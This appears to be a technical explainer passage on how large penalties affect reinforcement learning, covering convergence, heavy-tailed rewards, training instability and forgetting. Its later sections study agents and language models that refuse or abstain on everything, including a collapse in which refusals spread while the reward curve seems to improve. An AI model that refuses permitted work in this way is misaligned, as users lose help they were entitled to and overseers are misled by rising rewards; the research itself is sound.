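Economists can work with infinite penalties when the agent can always keep its expected reward finite. Ma, Stachurski and Toda (2020), in *Unbounded Dynamic Programming via the Q-Transform*, consider a household that decides how much of its wealth to spend and receives a reward of minus infinity if it ever consumes nothing. They assume that the expected reward from living on next period's income alone is finite, so the household can meet this condition by leaving itself enough to live on. They track the discounted expected value of what comes after the current reward, rather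 than the value of the state. That quantity stays bounded, so the usual contraction argument applies.

An infinite penalty can work as an absolute ban, provided the agent always has an option that is certain to avoid the outcome. Where every option carries some risk, a large finite penalty works better. Any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues already makes the least risky policies optimal, and because it is finite, a risk of one in ten still lowers the expected return more than a risk of one in a billion.

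Tsitsiklis addresses a related problem in tasks without discounting, where an agent that never reaches its goal can accumulate an infinite total cost even though each step's cost is finite. His proof allows for such policies as long as at least one policy reliably reaches the goal, but it also requires the estimates to stay bounded. He mentions that this can be ensured by forcing them back into a fixed range whenever they grow too large. Theory supports this cap, but it applies to value estimates rather than rewards, and the range must be wide enough to contain the true values so that the cap doesn't change the answer.

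### Penalties with no upper limit

For the crash penalty that grows with the square of the speed, one way to repair the argument is to divide the value of each state by a positive weight that grows with the state, here perhaps 1 plus the squared speed, and measure error as the largest gap between the divided values. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) explains this method. The gap can be finite even when the values themselves have no limit, and the update is still a contraction if discounting outpaces the weight's growth from one step to the next. However, Ma and colleagues report that suitable weights are generally hard to find when rewards are unbounded below, as they are with unlimited penalties.

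Random penalties raise a separate difficulty, because their variance may be infinite even when their average is finite. If the variance is finite, removing the bound on penalties weakens the guarantees only slightly. *Quantile of Means* (2026) extends a regret guarantee from bounded losses to non-negative losses with finite variance. The result is the same up to constants, except that it loses a refinement that gives a better regret bound on some problems.

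Infinite variance does slow learning. For example, if an accident's severity is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^−1.5, about one accident in 32 has a severity above 10, and one in 1,000 has a severity above 100. The average severity is 3, but the variance is infinite because of the rare, enormous accidents. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed.

Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that with such rewards, learning the rewards eventually becomes harder than learning how the world responds to actions, and they offer algorithms with near-optimal regret. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) studies agents that estimate values as weighted sums of features. If the average of the reward's size raised to the power m is finite, for some m between 1 and 2, total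 regret over K episodes grows with K^(1/m), and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes 4 times as many episodes when m = 2, which corresponds to finite variance, and 8 times as many when m = 1.5.

Many of these methods limit the influence of extreme samples, as clipping does, but they set the limit differently. In the accident example, a fixed cap of 10 lowers the average recorded severity from 3 to about 2.37, and more data will not correct that error. A cap of 1,000 gives about 2.94. An algorithm that raises its limit as data accumulate can therefore stabilize the early estimates and still approach the true average. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) applies the limit to the updates rather than to the rewards, adjusts it during training,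 and proves performance guarantees for the resulting method. Its experiments include rewards with a tail index of 1.2, which means a heavier tail than the 1.5 in the accident example.

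## Why do very large penalties destabilise learning?

The convergence proofs allow penalties of any finite size, but they don't cover neural networks, which most current agents use. Very large penalties can make a network's training unstable, a word people use for three different faults in a value estimate. The estimate may be large but correct, which makes small differences between actions hard to learn. It may be noisy, jumping around the right answer. Or it may diverge, moving further from the right answer with every update.

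### Large but correct estimates

If the warehouse robot's shortcut is certain to injure a worker, its correct value is −10,000, and there is no noise to average out. But the network has to output −10,000 for that action while staying precise enough to separate values of 0 and 1 for others. An error of 0.1% on the large value is 10, which equals the reward for ten deliveries.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested the effect of reward size alone by adding 100 to every reward in simulated robot tasks with no end. At a discount factor of 0.99, this raises every value by 10,000 without changing which policy is best. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, four standard algorithms lost between 55% and 96% of their advantage over random actions. On Humanoid, three of the four ended up worse than random. Subtracting 100 did similar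 damage. Wan and colleagues explain that errors in approximating the large shared part of the values can mask the small differences between states, which are all the agent needs. The damage disappeared when they subtracted a running estimate of the average reward from every reward.

A penalty of 100 for a single kind of event did much less harm. In the same study, raising the penalty for a fall or a flip from 1 to 100 usually reduced the number of falls and left the rest of the reward about the same. With one algorithm, Humanoid's falls dropped from 215 to 2 per 10,000 steps, while its other reward went from 7.64 to 7.61 per step. Ant, a four-legged robot, did lose reward with three of the four algorithms. A robot that falls twice in 10,000 steps loses about 0.02 per step to the penalty, so its values shift by about 2 on average rather than 10,000.

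Large penalties therefore seem to do the most harm when they affect nearly every state. This may partly explain why the drone trained by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues failed to converge with penalties above 1. It broke its constraint on most steps, so a penalty of 10 would at first have lowered almost all of its value estimates.

### Noise from rare accidents

Now suppose that each delivery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a worker, and that each injury carries the full penalty of 10,000. The mean penalty is 1 per delivery, which cancels the reward for the parcel. The variance is 9,999, as in the earlier comparison of rare and common accidents, so the standard deviation is about 100. The average over n deliveries has a typical error of 100/√n, so the robot would need about a million deliveries, with about 100 injuries, to estimate the mean penalty to within 0.1. After 10,000 deliveries,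 there is a 37% chance that it has injured nobody and estimates the mean penalty at 0, a 37% chance that it has injured one person and correctly estimates 1, and a 26% chance that it has injured more and estimates 2 or higher.

Those figures assume a plain average. With a constant learning rate, the estimate never settles, however long training lasts. At a rate of 0.1, one injury moves it by about 1,000, and its standard deviation stays at about 23. Reducing that to 0.1 requires a learning rate of about 0.000002. The estimate would then need some 350,000 updates to cover half the distance to a new value, and the robot would learn everything else just as slowly.

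This gets worse as accidents get rarer. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car whose return is between −1 and 1 unless it crashes. If a crash has probability p, its penalty L has to be much larger than 1/p to matter next to the ordinary returns. The variance of the return grows with pL², so it is also much larger than 1/p. The table gives the borderline case, in which the penalty is 1/p and the expected penalty is 1.

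| Chance of accident | Penalty | Standard deviation | Trials for a typical error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 million |

Every row comes to about 100 accidents because estimating any rare event's frequency to within 10% takes about that many occurrences. Capping the penalty stops the noise from swamping the ordinary rewards that go into the same estimate, but it doesn't reduce the number of accidents needed. If the designer caps the injury penalty at 10, its mean falls to 0.001 and its standard deviation to 0.1, and the robot still needs about 100 injuries to learn the mean to within 10%.

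Noise can make an agent less cautious. Q-learning builds its targets from the highest available estimate, and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how this makes noisy targets too optimistic. If the robot has five equally risky routes and has tried each 10,000 times, there is a 90% chance that at least one has never led to the penalty, and the maximum will favour that route.

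Recent work on language models has measured the effect of noisy returns on training. PPO, a widely used algorithm, trains one network to act and a second one, the critic, to predict returns. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, split the average squared size of the critic's gradient (the vector that determines how each weight changes) into two parts. For the critic's last layer, with input features h, prediction V and return R, it is

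$$\lVert h\rVert^2\Big[\big(V-\mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(R)\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets shrinks as the critic improves, but the second doesn't. For the warehouse robot, a prediction that is off by 10 adds 100 to the brackets and the randomness of injuries adds 9,999, so even a bad critic's updates would be about 99% noise.

When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on programming problems, prompts with more variable returns tended to produce larger critic gradients, and this tendency was stronger at later checkpoints. They divided each prompt's weight in the critic's loss by the standard deviation of its returns and made two other changes. Their method stayed stable across programming, mathematics and search tasks, while every alternative collapsed in at least one. Most of these comparisons used one run per method. In the one they repeated, the strongest alternative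 collapsed in two of three runs, and their method collapsed in none of three.

None of these tasks involved a catastrophe, and the remedy might not work for tasks that do. Zhou and colleagues estimate the variability of each programming prompt from a group of 32 attempts. An accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would be absent from 99.7% of such groups, so a dangerous prompt could look unusually predictable and receive *more* weight.

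### Updates that grow with the square of the target

Van Hasselt and colleagues, whose criticism of reward clipping came up earlier, also worked out how the size of a target affects each layer of a network. Suppose that the network computes features h from its input and multiplies them by a matrix W to get its prediction. The updates for one example are

$$\Delta W = -\alpha\,\delta\,h^{\top}, \qquad \Delta\theta = -\alpha\,J\,W^{\top}\delta$$

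Here δ is the error (prediction minus target), θ stands for the weights in the lower layers, and J describes how the features change with those weights. The error grows in proportion to the targets. So does W, because the last layer must scale the features to match the targets. The update to W contains only the error, but the update to the lower layers contains the error multiplied by W. Van Hasselt and colleagues write that each doubling of the targets therefore quadruples the updates to the lower layers "for no clear reason", so targets 1,000 times larger make those updates a million times larger.

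The lower layers' update grows with the square of the penalty only once W has grown to match the targets. When a network first trains on a large penalty, W is still small and the update is only proportional to the penalty, but even that can destabilise learning. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, divide errors by a running measure of their scale. They warn that a reward far larger than any before it must be included in that measure before the agent learns from it, because the update could otherwise be enormous. This takes some care in systems where many copies of the agent collect experience at once.

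In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues measured gradients on 57 Atari games, using a later variant of DQN. The median gradient sizes for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, and almost four with DQN's usual clipping of rewards and errors. No single learning rate can suit updates that differ by a factor of a million, which supports DQN's original reason for clipping. But because these figures compare different games, they don't show how much gradients vary within one task that has both small rewards and a huge penalty.

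A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to that case. A network learned to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones, mostly between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Plain gradient descent did best with a learning rate of about 0.0003, which was low enough to keep the large targets from destabilising learning, but its error hardly fell between one large target and the next. When van Hasselt and colleagues normalised the targets with Pop-Art, their own method, the best learning rate was ten times higher and the network learned much faster.

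Newer designs reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one critic on many versions of a reward and notes that, with squared error, the versions on a larger scale can dominate what the critic learns. The experiments showed no extra instability, but most of the rewards stayed within a controlled range, and some of the underlying algorithms already normalize rewards or predict a distribution over value ranges instead of a single number.

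### How one penalty reaches harmless states

An update for one dangerous action can also change the values of safe ones, though not when each value is stored separately in a table. Suppose the robot uses a table and is approaching a worker. It can either drive on or brake, and both estimates start at 0. The robot drives on and injures the worker, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for driving on drops to −1,000. The estimate for braking stays at 0. The target for the previous step is the discounted value of the *best* next action, which is still 0, so the penalty does not lower the estimate for that step.

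In a network, if half of the update for driving on carries over to braking, the estimate for braking falls to −500. The best next action then appears to be worth −500, and the state one step earlier gets a target of −495, although the robot could brake safely from there. Building targets from other estimates is called bootstrapping, and it can pass the error back along every route that leads to the worker.

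Experience can correct this, but slowly. When the robot brakes and nothing happens, the estimate for braking rises by 50. Because the weights are shared, the estimate for driving on also rises by 25, even though driving on is as dangerous as before. Updates to one estimate keep shifting the other until the network learns to tell the two actions apart. With a penalty of 10, these shifts are a thousandth of the size, and the reward from a few deliveries can outweigh them.

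### When estimates diverge

Under some conditions the estimates get steadily worse. Suppose that a network's only weight is w, that it values one state at w and the next at 2w, and that all rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. If the agent learns only from the step between the two states, each update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = w\,\big[1+\alpha(2\gamma-1)\big]$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, every update multiplies w by 1.098. If w starts at −1, it reaches about −11,500 after 100 updates. Each update moves the target further than it moves the estimate, so the error grows. If the agent also learns equally often from the second state, where the episode ends with a reward of 0, each pair of updates multiplies w by about 0.66 and the error shrinks towards zero.

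Divergence of this kind can arise when an algorithm combines what Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the deadly triad: a function that shares weights between states (such as a network), bootstrapping, and learning from data that a different policy collected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) traces the danger to updates that inadvertently change the estimate used as a target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even the best-known example, published by Leemon Baird in 1995, uses a linear function. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that a basic bootstrapping method with a linear function does converge when it learns from data collected by its own policy.

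The size of the penalty can only affect where w starts, not the growth factor of 1.098. An initial error 10,000 times smaller would take just 99 more updates to reach the same level, so in a linear system a cap delays divergence but can't prevent it. In a deep network, a large update could also change which states share features, which might start a divergence that a smaller update would have avoided.

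DQN has all three ingredients and usually works. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes its stability to two techniques: training on a random sample of stored experience, and computing targets with an older copy of the network. *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) reports that deep agents seem to suffer "soft divergence", in which value estimates become wrong without growing indefinitely. Bounded rewards at least make such errors easier to spot. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, any estimate above 100 or below −100 must be wrong, whereas with a penalty of 10,000, an estimate of −50,000 could be right.

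### Policy gradients and normalized batches

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly. They make an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower, in proportion to the difference. The simplest version multiplies the update by the whole return, so all of the return's noise enters the gradient.

A common remedy is to subtract the batch's average return from each return and divide the result by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 returns, of which 999 are close to 0 and one, from an injury, is −10,000. The mean is −10 and the standard deviation is about 316. An ordinary difference of 1 between two routes shrinks to 0.003, so the robot learns almost nothing from the batch about which route is better. The injury's return becomes −31.6. At one injury per 10,000 deliveries, about one batch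 in ten contains an injury, and the robot learns about its routes as usual from the other nine.

If the penalty were a million, the injury would *still* become −31.6, and only the ordinary differences would shrink, to 0.00003. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove this for any group of returns with only two distinct values. If a share ρ of the group has the higher value, the normalized values are

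$$A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

Neither depends on the size of the penalty. An agent trained this way may not learn how severe an accident is even if the designer never caps the penalty.

He and colleagues ran into this problem with language models that could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −p/(1 − p), where p was the accuracy the user asked for. The penalty therefore rose from 1 at p = 0.5 to 9 at p = 0.9 and 99 at p = 0.99. Most groups of sampled answers had only one or two distinct rewards, and with normalization the models abstained about equally often whatever p was.

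Dropping the division by the standard deviation allowed the size of the penalty to affect the gradient, but the largest penalties could then dominate it. With penalties at full size, the model learned fairly early to treat the levels of p differently, although its abstention rate fluctuated sharply during training. He and colleagues also tried multiplying every reward by 1 − p, which keeps the penalty below 1 without changing when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, but the model then failed to learn to treat the levels differently. They settled on starting with full-size rewards and gradually shrinking them.

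This is limited evidence about large penalties. The models trained only with p up to 0.9, so the largest penalty was 9, though even that caused fluctuations. All these versions also scored about the same on the final tests, so unsteady training didn't necessarily produce a worse model.

### What Adam, gradient clipping and Huber loss fix

Training software includes several protections against large updates. These limit the damage from a single update, but they do not reduce the number of accidents an agent must encounter before it can estimate how likely accidents are.

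Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the designer multiplies all rewards by 1,000, Adam largely cancels the change. It handles rare spikes less well. With its usual settings, a gradient 10,000 times the normal size shrinks the updates that follow by a factor of about 316, and they take more than 10,000 steps to recover. The spike itself moves the weights about as far as 32 ordinary updates would. This protects the network but makes the accident count for far too little, so the average penalty it learns can end up well below the true one. In the binary-number experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues also tried RMSprop, which rescales gradients in a similar way, and it did about as well as plain gradient descent.

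Gradient clipping shortens a batch's gradient whenever it exceeds a set length. This prevents a single huge update, but it scales down every example's contribution by the same factor. Suppose that ordinary examples have gradients of length 1 pointing in similar directions, the limit is also 1, and one accident has a gradient of length 10,000. In a batch of 512, the accident shrinks every other example's contribution about 20-fold. If the designer splits the batch into four smaller batches, the accident shrinks the contributions of the other examples in its own batch about 78-fold but doesn't affect the 384 examples in the other three.

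Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of split but warn that smaller batches average out less noise. When they split the batch without also correcting for noisy prompts, a temporary drop in performance turned into a lasting collapse.

Huber loss treats small errors like squared error but stops the gradient from growing once an error passes a threshold. Clipping the errors, as the 2015 version of DQN did, has the same effect. The drawback is that the estimate no longer settles at the average. For the robot that injures a worker once in 10,000 deliveries, a threshold of 1 means that each injury pushes the estimated penalty per delivery up with a gradient of 1, however large the penalty, while each safe delivery pushes it down with a gradient equal to the estimate. These balance when the estimate is about 0.0001, although the true average is 1. For an accident this rare, Huber loss has almost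 the same effect as capping the penalty at 1.

If the accident is certain, Huber loss leads to the right value, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update moves the estimate by at most 0.1, so it takes about 100,000 updates to reach −10,000.

### Forgetting a catastrophe

An agent that has learned to avoid an accident stops collecting examples of it, and its network can then forget what it learned from them. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) showed this in a task simple enough to solve by hand. A player on a hill moves left or right and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. DQN quickly learned to turn back near the edge. With further training, it alternated between that policy and always walking right, and the rate of falls levelled off above zero.

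Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the changing mix of data. Once the agent behaves safely, falls make up a shrinking share of its training examples, even if it keeps every past experience. Updates for common states keep changing the shared weights, and there are too few falls to correct the estimate for the edge, so the edge eventually looks attractive again. A table doesn't have this problem because its entries are updated separately.

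A fall in this game carried no special penalty; it ended the episode, so the player lost the reward it could still have earned. Forgetting can therefore happen without a huge penalty, and a cap won't prevent it. But a large penalty makes each repeated mistake more disruptive. By the time the robot injures someone again, its estimate may have drifted back towards 0, which would make the error close to 10,000 again.

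The usual tools didn't help much here either. These networks still had catastrophes when trained with Adam, and replaying failures more often brought no improvement. Adding a second network that predicted the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps did help. Half of its training examples came from the run-up to past catastrophes, even after catastrophes had become rare, and the agent's targets included a penalty proportional to the predicted probability. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, while the best runs with the second network had a few hundred.

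Lipton et al. found that training was more stable when they phased this penalty in gradually, over a million steps in Cart-Pole. He et al. instead started with their penalties at full size and shrank them, because they wanted the model to learn the differences between penalties early.

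## When is refusing to act the optimal policy?

Suppose the warehouse robot's training has none of these faults, and the robot learns the true value of every action. It may still wait forever, because waiting can be the policy with the highest expected return under the rewards it was given, and more stable training wouldn't change that.

### The indifference point

The robot earns 1 for a delivery, receives a penalty of L if it injures a worker, and gets 0 for waiting. Assume that a trip with an injury doesn't deliver the parcel. If the probability of an injury is p, the expected reward for setting out is

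$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - p\,L$$

Setting out beats waiting when this is above 0, which means

$$p < \frac{1}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the indifference point, the probability of harm at which acting and not acting have equal expected reward.

| Penalty L | Indifference point | Trips per injury at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 101 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
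| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,001 |

If the robot's risk estimates never fall below 0.1%, perhaps because people walk through every aisle, any penalty above 999 makes it wait forever. At a risk of exactly 0.1%, a trip is worth +0.001 with a penalty of 998 and −0.001 with a penalty of 1,000, so the best policy switches abruptly from always delivering to never delivering. If the routes have different risks, raising the penalty rules them out one at a time, starting with the most dangerous.

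An accident that ends the episode makes the robot more cautious than the penalty L alone would. Suppose an injury closes the warehouse, so the robot loses safe future deliveries worth V. Ignoring discounting, it should make a risky trip only if p is below 1/(1 + L + V). With a penalty of 10, the prospect of losing future deliveries worth 100 lowers this limit from 9.1% to 0.9%.

### When waiting is a mistake

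The designer rated one injury as equal to 10,000 lost deliveries. At a risk of 0.1% per trip, the robot would injure one worker every 1,000 trips on average, so the harm would be about ten times the benefit. The robot is right to wait by the designer's own standard. Waiting is wrong only if the penalty overstates the severity of an injury, the robot overestimates the risk, or the reward omits some costs of waiting.

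A designer might think an injury is as bad as 500 lost deliveries but set the penalty at 10,000 to be safe. At the true severity of 500, the indifference point is about a 0.2% risk of injury, so a robot facing a 0.1% risk should deliver, but the inflated penalty makes it refuse. Lowering the penalty to 500 is the right fix here and makes the penalty more accurate.

If the penalty is right but the true risk of injury is only 0.005%, a delivery is worth about 0.5 and the robot should set out. But it would take tens of thousands of trips without an injury to show that the risk is this low, and the robot can't collect that evidence while it stays parked.

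If the parcel contains medicine and failing to deliver it does harm worth c, the indifference point rises to (1 + c)/(1 + L + c). The denominator includes c because a trip that ends in an injury doesn't deliver the medicine either. With a penalty of 10,000 and a risk of 0.1%, the robot should deliver once c exceeds about 9. If the designer leaves c out and lowers the penalty enough for the robot to deliver the medicine, the robot will also take the same risk to deliver a box of pens.

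Waiting is optimal only if every useful action is riskier than the indifference point, so the best remedy is often a safer way to act. If driving slowly cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.005%, the robot will deliver even at the full penalty. Capping the penalty at 10 would also make it deliver, but it would accept any route that injures a worker on fewer than one trip in 11.

### What happens when designers raise the penalty

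Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of penalties in SafeLife, a set of grid games in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules. The penalties are for side effects, meaning damage to patterns that aren't part of the agent's task.

In the hardest task, the agent has to build new patterns without disturbing the fragile ones nearby. The final score adds 75 times the task reward and a speed bonus of up to 25, then subtracts 200 times the side effects. Every agent scored below zero, so a dummy agent that took no actions would have beaten them all by scoring zero. Inaction still wasn't optimal, because an agent that built half of its pattern and disturbed nothing would have scored higher. The agents learned neither strategy.

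The agents did give up in an easier task, removing patterns. Varying the penalty below about 0.35 made little difference to safety or performance. Above that, performance dropped quickly and side effects soon fell to near zero. Weights & Biases found no intermediate penalty that worked well, because safety improved only after performance had fallen, and in between both got worse.

An abrupt change is what the indifference point predicts when most useful actions carry similar risks. But the stretch where both got worse can't be optimal behaviour. Suppose the best policy at a penalty of L₁ earns task reward R₁ and does harm H₁, while the best policy at a larger penalty L₂ earns R₂ and does harm H₂. Each must score at least as well as the other at its own penalty:

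$$R_1 - L_1H_1 \ge R_2 - L_1H_2, \qquad R_2 - L_2H_2 \ge R_1 - L_2H_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives (L₂ − L₁)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0, so a larger penalty never increases the harm done by the best policy. If harm rises with the penalty, or performance falls with no gain in safety, the agents haven't found the best policy.

In SafeLife's third task, agents had to reach an exit, and none of the penalties produced safe behaviour. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the agents never reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones.

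In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) varied the penalty for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The robot earns reward for forward speed and must keep one part of its body within a set height range. During training, a safety override takes control when the robot proposes an action that looks too risky. The robot then receives the penalty, and the episode ends. Wagener and colleagues tested one override that planned 16 steps ahead and another that checked only the next step. With both, larger penalties made the trained robot safer when it ran without the override, but lowered its return. Larger penalties also made it learn to be safe sooner.

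Imperfect learning probably explains some of the lost return. Wagener and colleagues prove that if the robot always has an action that doesn't trigger the override, any penalty above zero makes it optimal never to trigger it, so the best policy is the same at every penalty size. Their results suggest that the override with the longer plan meets this condition, yet the return still fell as the penalty rose. A robot that still makes mistakes may keep further from the limits when mistakes are penalized more heavily. With the simpler override, the robot could run out of permitted actions, and it needed a relatively large penalty to learn to be safe.

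### Language models that can decline to answer

For a language model, the equivalent of waiting is to say "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models in each test question to answer only if they are more than t confident. The scoring matches He and colleagues' rewards: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. A model with a probability q of being right then expects

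$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when q is above t, which is the same rule as the robot's, with L = t/(1 − t) and a probability of harm of 1 − q. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.

Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 0 and guessing is optimal. The proposal in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* would change that, but the paper acknowledges that its framework doesn't distinguish between errors of different magnitudes. It argues that matching penalties to real-world harms would be impractical because those harms depend on the problem, the application and the users.

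Models also differ in how they respond to this kind of instruction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, without a stated threshold, one model, Gemma 27B, switched from mostly answering to mostly abstaining when its confidence fell below about 38.6%. That would be optimal if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.63 and the reward for a right answer were 1. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model was moderately too cautious because it gave too little weight to its confidence.

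Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the opposite fault when they stated the penalty rather than the threshold. They told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right averages −9.1 points per question, so it would do far better by refusing every question.

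Training with the penalty had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with penalties from 0 to 10. The last two columns below show the resulting models' scores per 100 problems, first with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer and then with 10.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
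|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 removed 8.65 wrong answers per 100 problems but also lost 25.7 correct ones, or about three correct answers for each error avoided. That is a good trade if an error is as bad as ten lost correct answers, but over-cautious if it is only as bad as one. We therefore can't tell from the 34% abstention rate alone whether the model abstains too often.

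### Refusing too much even at the stated penalty

A model can also abstain more than its penalty justifies. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another small model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With penalties of 1 to 5, it made errors on fewer than 2% of puzzles and abstained on 5–10% of the easy ones and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

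Refusal wasn't optimal here, although this resembles the warehouse robot parking itself. The model trained with the larger penalty didn't find the better policy available. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 as if the penalty were 20, it still averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while refusing everything earns 0. That score excludes a separate training penalty of 10 points for each badly formatted answer, but more than 5% of answers would have to incur it to cancel the lead.

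The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly had the same problem. About 80 steps into training, it refused 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it refused only 10% of them but still refused more than 95% of the hard ones. Someone who had stopped training at step 80 would have concluded that a penalty of 10 causes paralysis.

One reason for such collapses is that refusing every question can score better than answering every question, even when it is far from the best policy. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −4 and a refusal scores 0, and a model is right 95% of the time on half of its questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Answering everything averages −0.5 per question, which is worse than refusing everything, but answering only the easier half and refusing the rest averages 0.375. A model that adjusts its overall willingness to answer before it learns to tell the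 two kinds of question apart will drift towards refusing them all.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this can happen under certain conditions, including that answering every question loses points on average. Within ten training steps, the models in their experiments stopped answering questions they could demonstrably still solve. The average reward rises towards zero as refusals spread, so a designer who watches only the reward curve will see an improvement. Che and colleagues avoided the collapse by training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the confidence threshold for refusing only afterwards.

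*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answering everything broke even at a penalty of 2.34, which implies that the model was right about 70% of the time. Below that penalty, it kept answering, even on most problems where its success rate before training was too low to justify an answer. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight earlier attempts, and on 1% of the others. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. The model seems to have responded largely to its overall accuracy, whereas an ideal model would decide each problem on its own odds. The exact figures may not carry over to other models, because the study used a single small model and few training runs.

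### Published driving rewards have the opposite fault

Published reward functions for driving suggest that designers do not routinely set penalties high enough to make inaction optimal. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined 10 in detail. For nine of those, they could compare the total reward for staying parked with the total for driving well until a crash halfway to the destination. Seven of the nine gave a higher total to the drive that ended in a crash.

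The warehouse robot fails a similar test when the penalty for injuring a worker is capped at 10. If it delivers 20 parcels and then injures a worker, it scores 20 − 10 = 10, while a robot that never moves scores 0.

Knox and colleagues then calculated the indifference point for each of the nine reward functions. They write p for the probability of success rather than harm, and convert it into the distance per crash at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

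$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\tfrac12\right)\times \text{trip length}$$

Suppose a reward function gives 1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. Driving is then worthwhile for any car that completes more than 10 trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km, that means more than 105 km between crashes, counting 5 km for the trip that ends in a crash midway. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of about 100,000.

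By Knox and colleagues' estimate, none of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. The comparison is rough, because the human figures cover only crashes reported to police and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game. But correcting for unreported crashes would do little to close a gap this large.

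These penalties were far too small to make refusal optimal for a competent driver. Trial and error may partly explain this. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues said they adjusted the reward until the trained car behaved acceptably. A team whose car refuses to move has a reason to lower the crash penalty, although Knox and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

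Knox and colleagues consider the argument for keeping the penalty low, which is that a car that still drives badly may correctly learn that staying parked is safer, and then never improve. With a reward of 1 for arriving, a car that crashes on one trip in 10 will stay parked at any penalty above 9. Once it crashes on only one trip in 10,000, it will keep driving at any penalty below 9,999. A penalty low enough to keep the car driving while it is unskilled is therefore far too lenient once it has improved. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

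## Why do agents freeze when acting would score better?

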